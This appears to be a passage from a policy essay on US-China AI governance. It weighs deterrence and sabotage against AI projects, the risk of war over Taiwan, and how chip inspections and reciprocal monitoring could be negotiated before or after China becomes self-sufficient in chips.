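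That last promise is hard to believe. The attacked country would have to accept that the attack was justified, even though the treaty does not require the council to approve it beforehand. A nuclear power that thought the evidence was wrong would be under great pressure to respond.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity, and are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. But they accept that a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. The threat of force is therefore least believable against early or minor violations, when acting on it would be least dangerous.

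In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider deterrence promising because it slows both countries down, whereas a race speeds both up. But they worry that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, which they regard as dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest agreements not to fortify data centres, as well as shared off-switches that would let countries stop a project without attacking it.

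Self-sufficiency could also make force more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would increase the chance of war over Taiwan. If China no longer needed TSMC's chips and the United States still did, a war that stopped TSMC's factories would hurt America's AI development far more than China's.

### Reaching an agreement before or after self-sufficiency

Monitoring would be much easier if it began before China expands its chip production. If inspectors track every new chip from the day an agreement starts, they need to search only for older ones. About 1.8 million H100-equivalents were inside China in early 2026. If 5% of them remained undeclared, inspectors would have 90,000 to find. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, 5% of Huawei's output in 2030 alone would be 600,000 to 900,000. Scher and colleagues also expect governments to become more likely to build secret facilities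 as they recognise AI's strategic importance.

A later agreement might be easier to reach in some respects. A self-sufficient China would not have to worry about Washington cutting off its chips over an unrelated dispute. It might also see equal limits as less of an attempt to keep it behind. The Soviet Union accepted limits on its missile numbers only after it had caught up with the United States. But the two governments would start inspections when there were far more chips to find and Washington had fewer rewards to offer.

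Washington could try to use its chip leverage early, while China still wants the supply. In return for chips or memory, it would ask China to declare all its accelerators and accept permanent inspections at its chip plants. It could not wait for built-in meters, which, by the estimates Ansari cites, would not be widespread until about 2031 to 2034. By then, Chinese factories may have removed much of the leverage needed to get Beijing to accept the meters. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with enough physical access can often do the same job in the meantime.

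Some of what the inspectors learned would remain useful even if China later expelled them. If its stock of chips then grew by half each year, the chips they had already counted would make up 67% of those in use after one year and 44% after two. Chip deliveries could persuade Beijing to admit inspectors, but it would need a reason that did not depend on those deliveries to let them stay. The best candidate is reciprocal access. If Chinese inspectors were working in American data centres, Beijing would lose its own view of American AI by expelling the Americans. Washington would have to accept Chinese inspectors from the beginning, which it might find harder than supplying the chips.

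Beijing would have a good reason to keep inspectors out of its chip plants, since they would see which foreign machines and parts the plants relied on. Washington could use that knowledge to tighten its export controls. The agreement could limit this risk by using inspectors from other countries and letting them report only the number of chips produced.

The United States and its allies could also agree to service the foreign chipmaking machines in China's factories for as long as inspectors had access to those factories. That would give China another reason to accept monitoring until its own machines were good enough to replace them, possibly well into the 2030s. But it would require Washington to keep Chinese chip factories running when many in Congress would rather shut them down.
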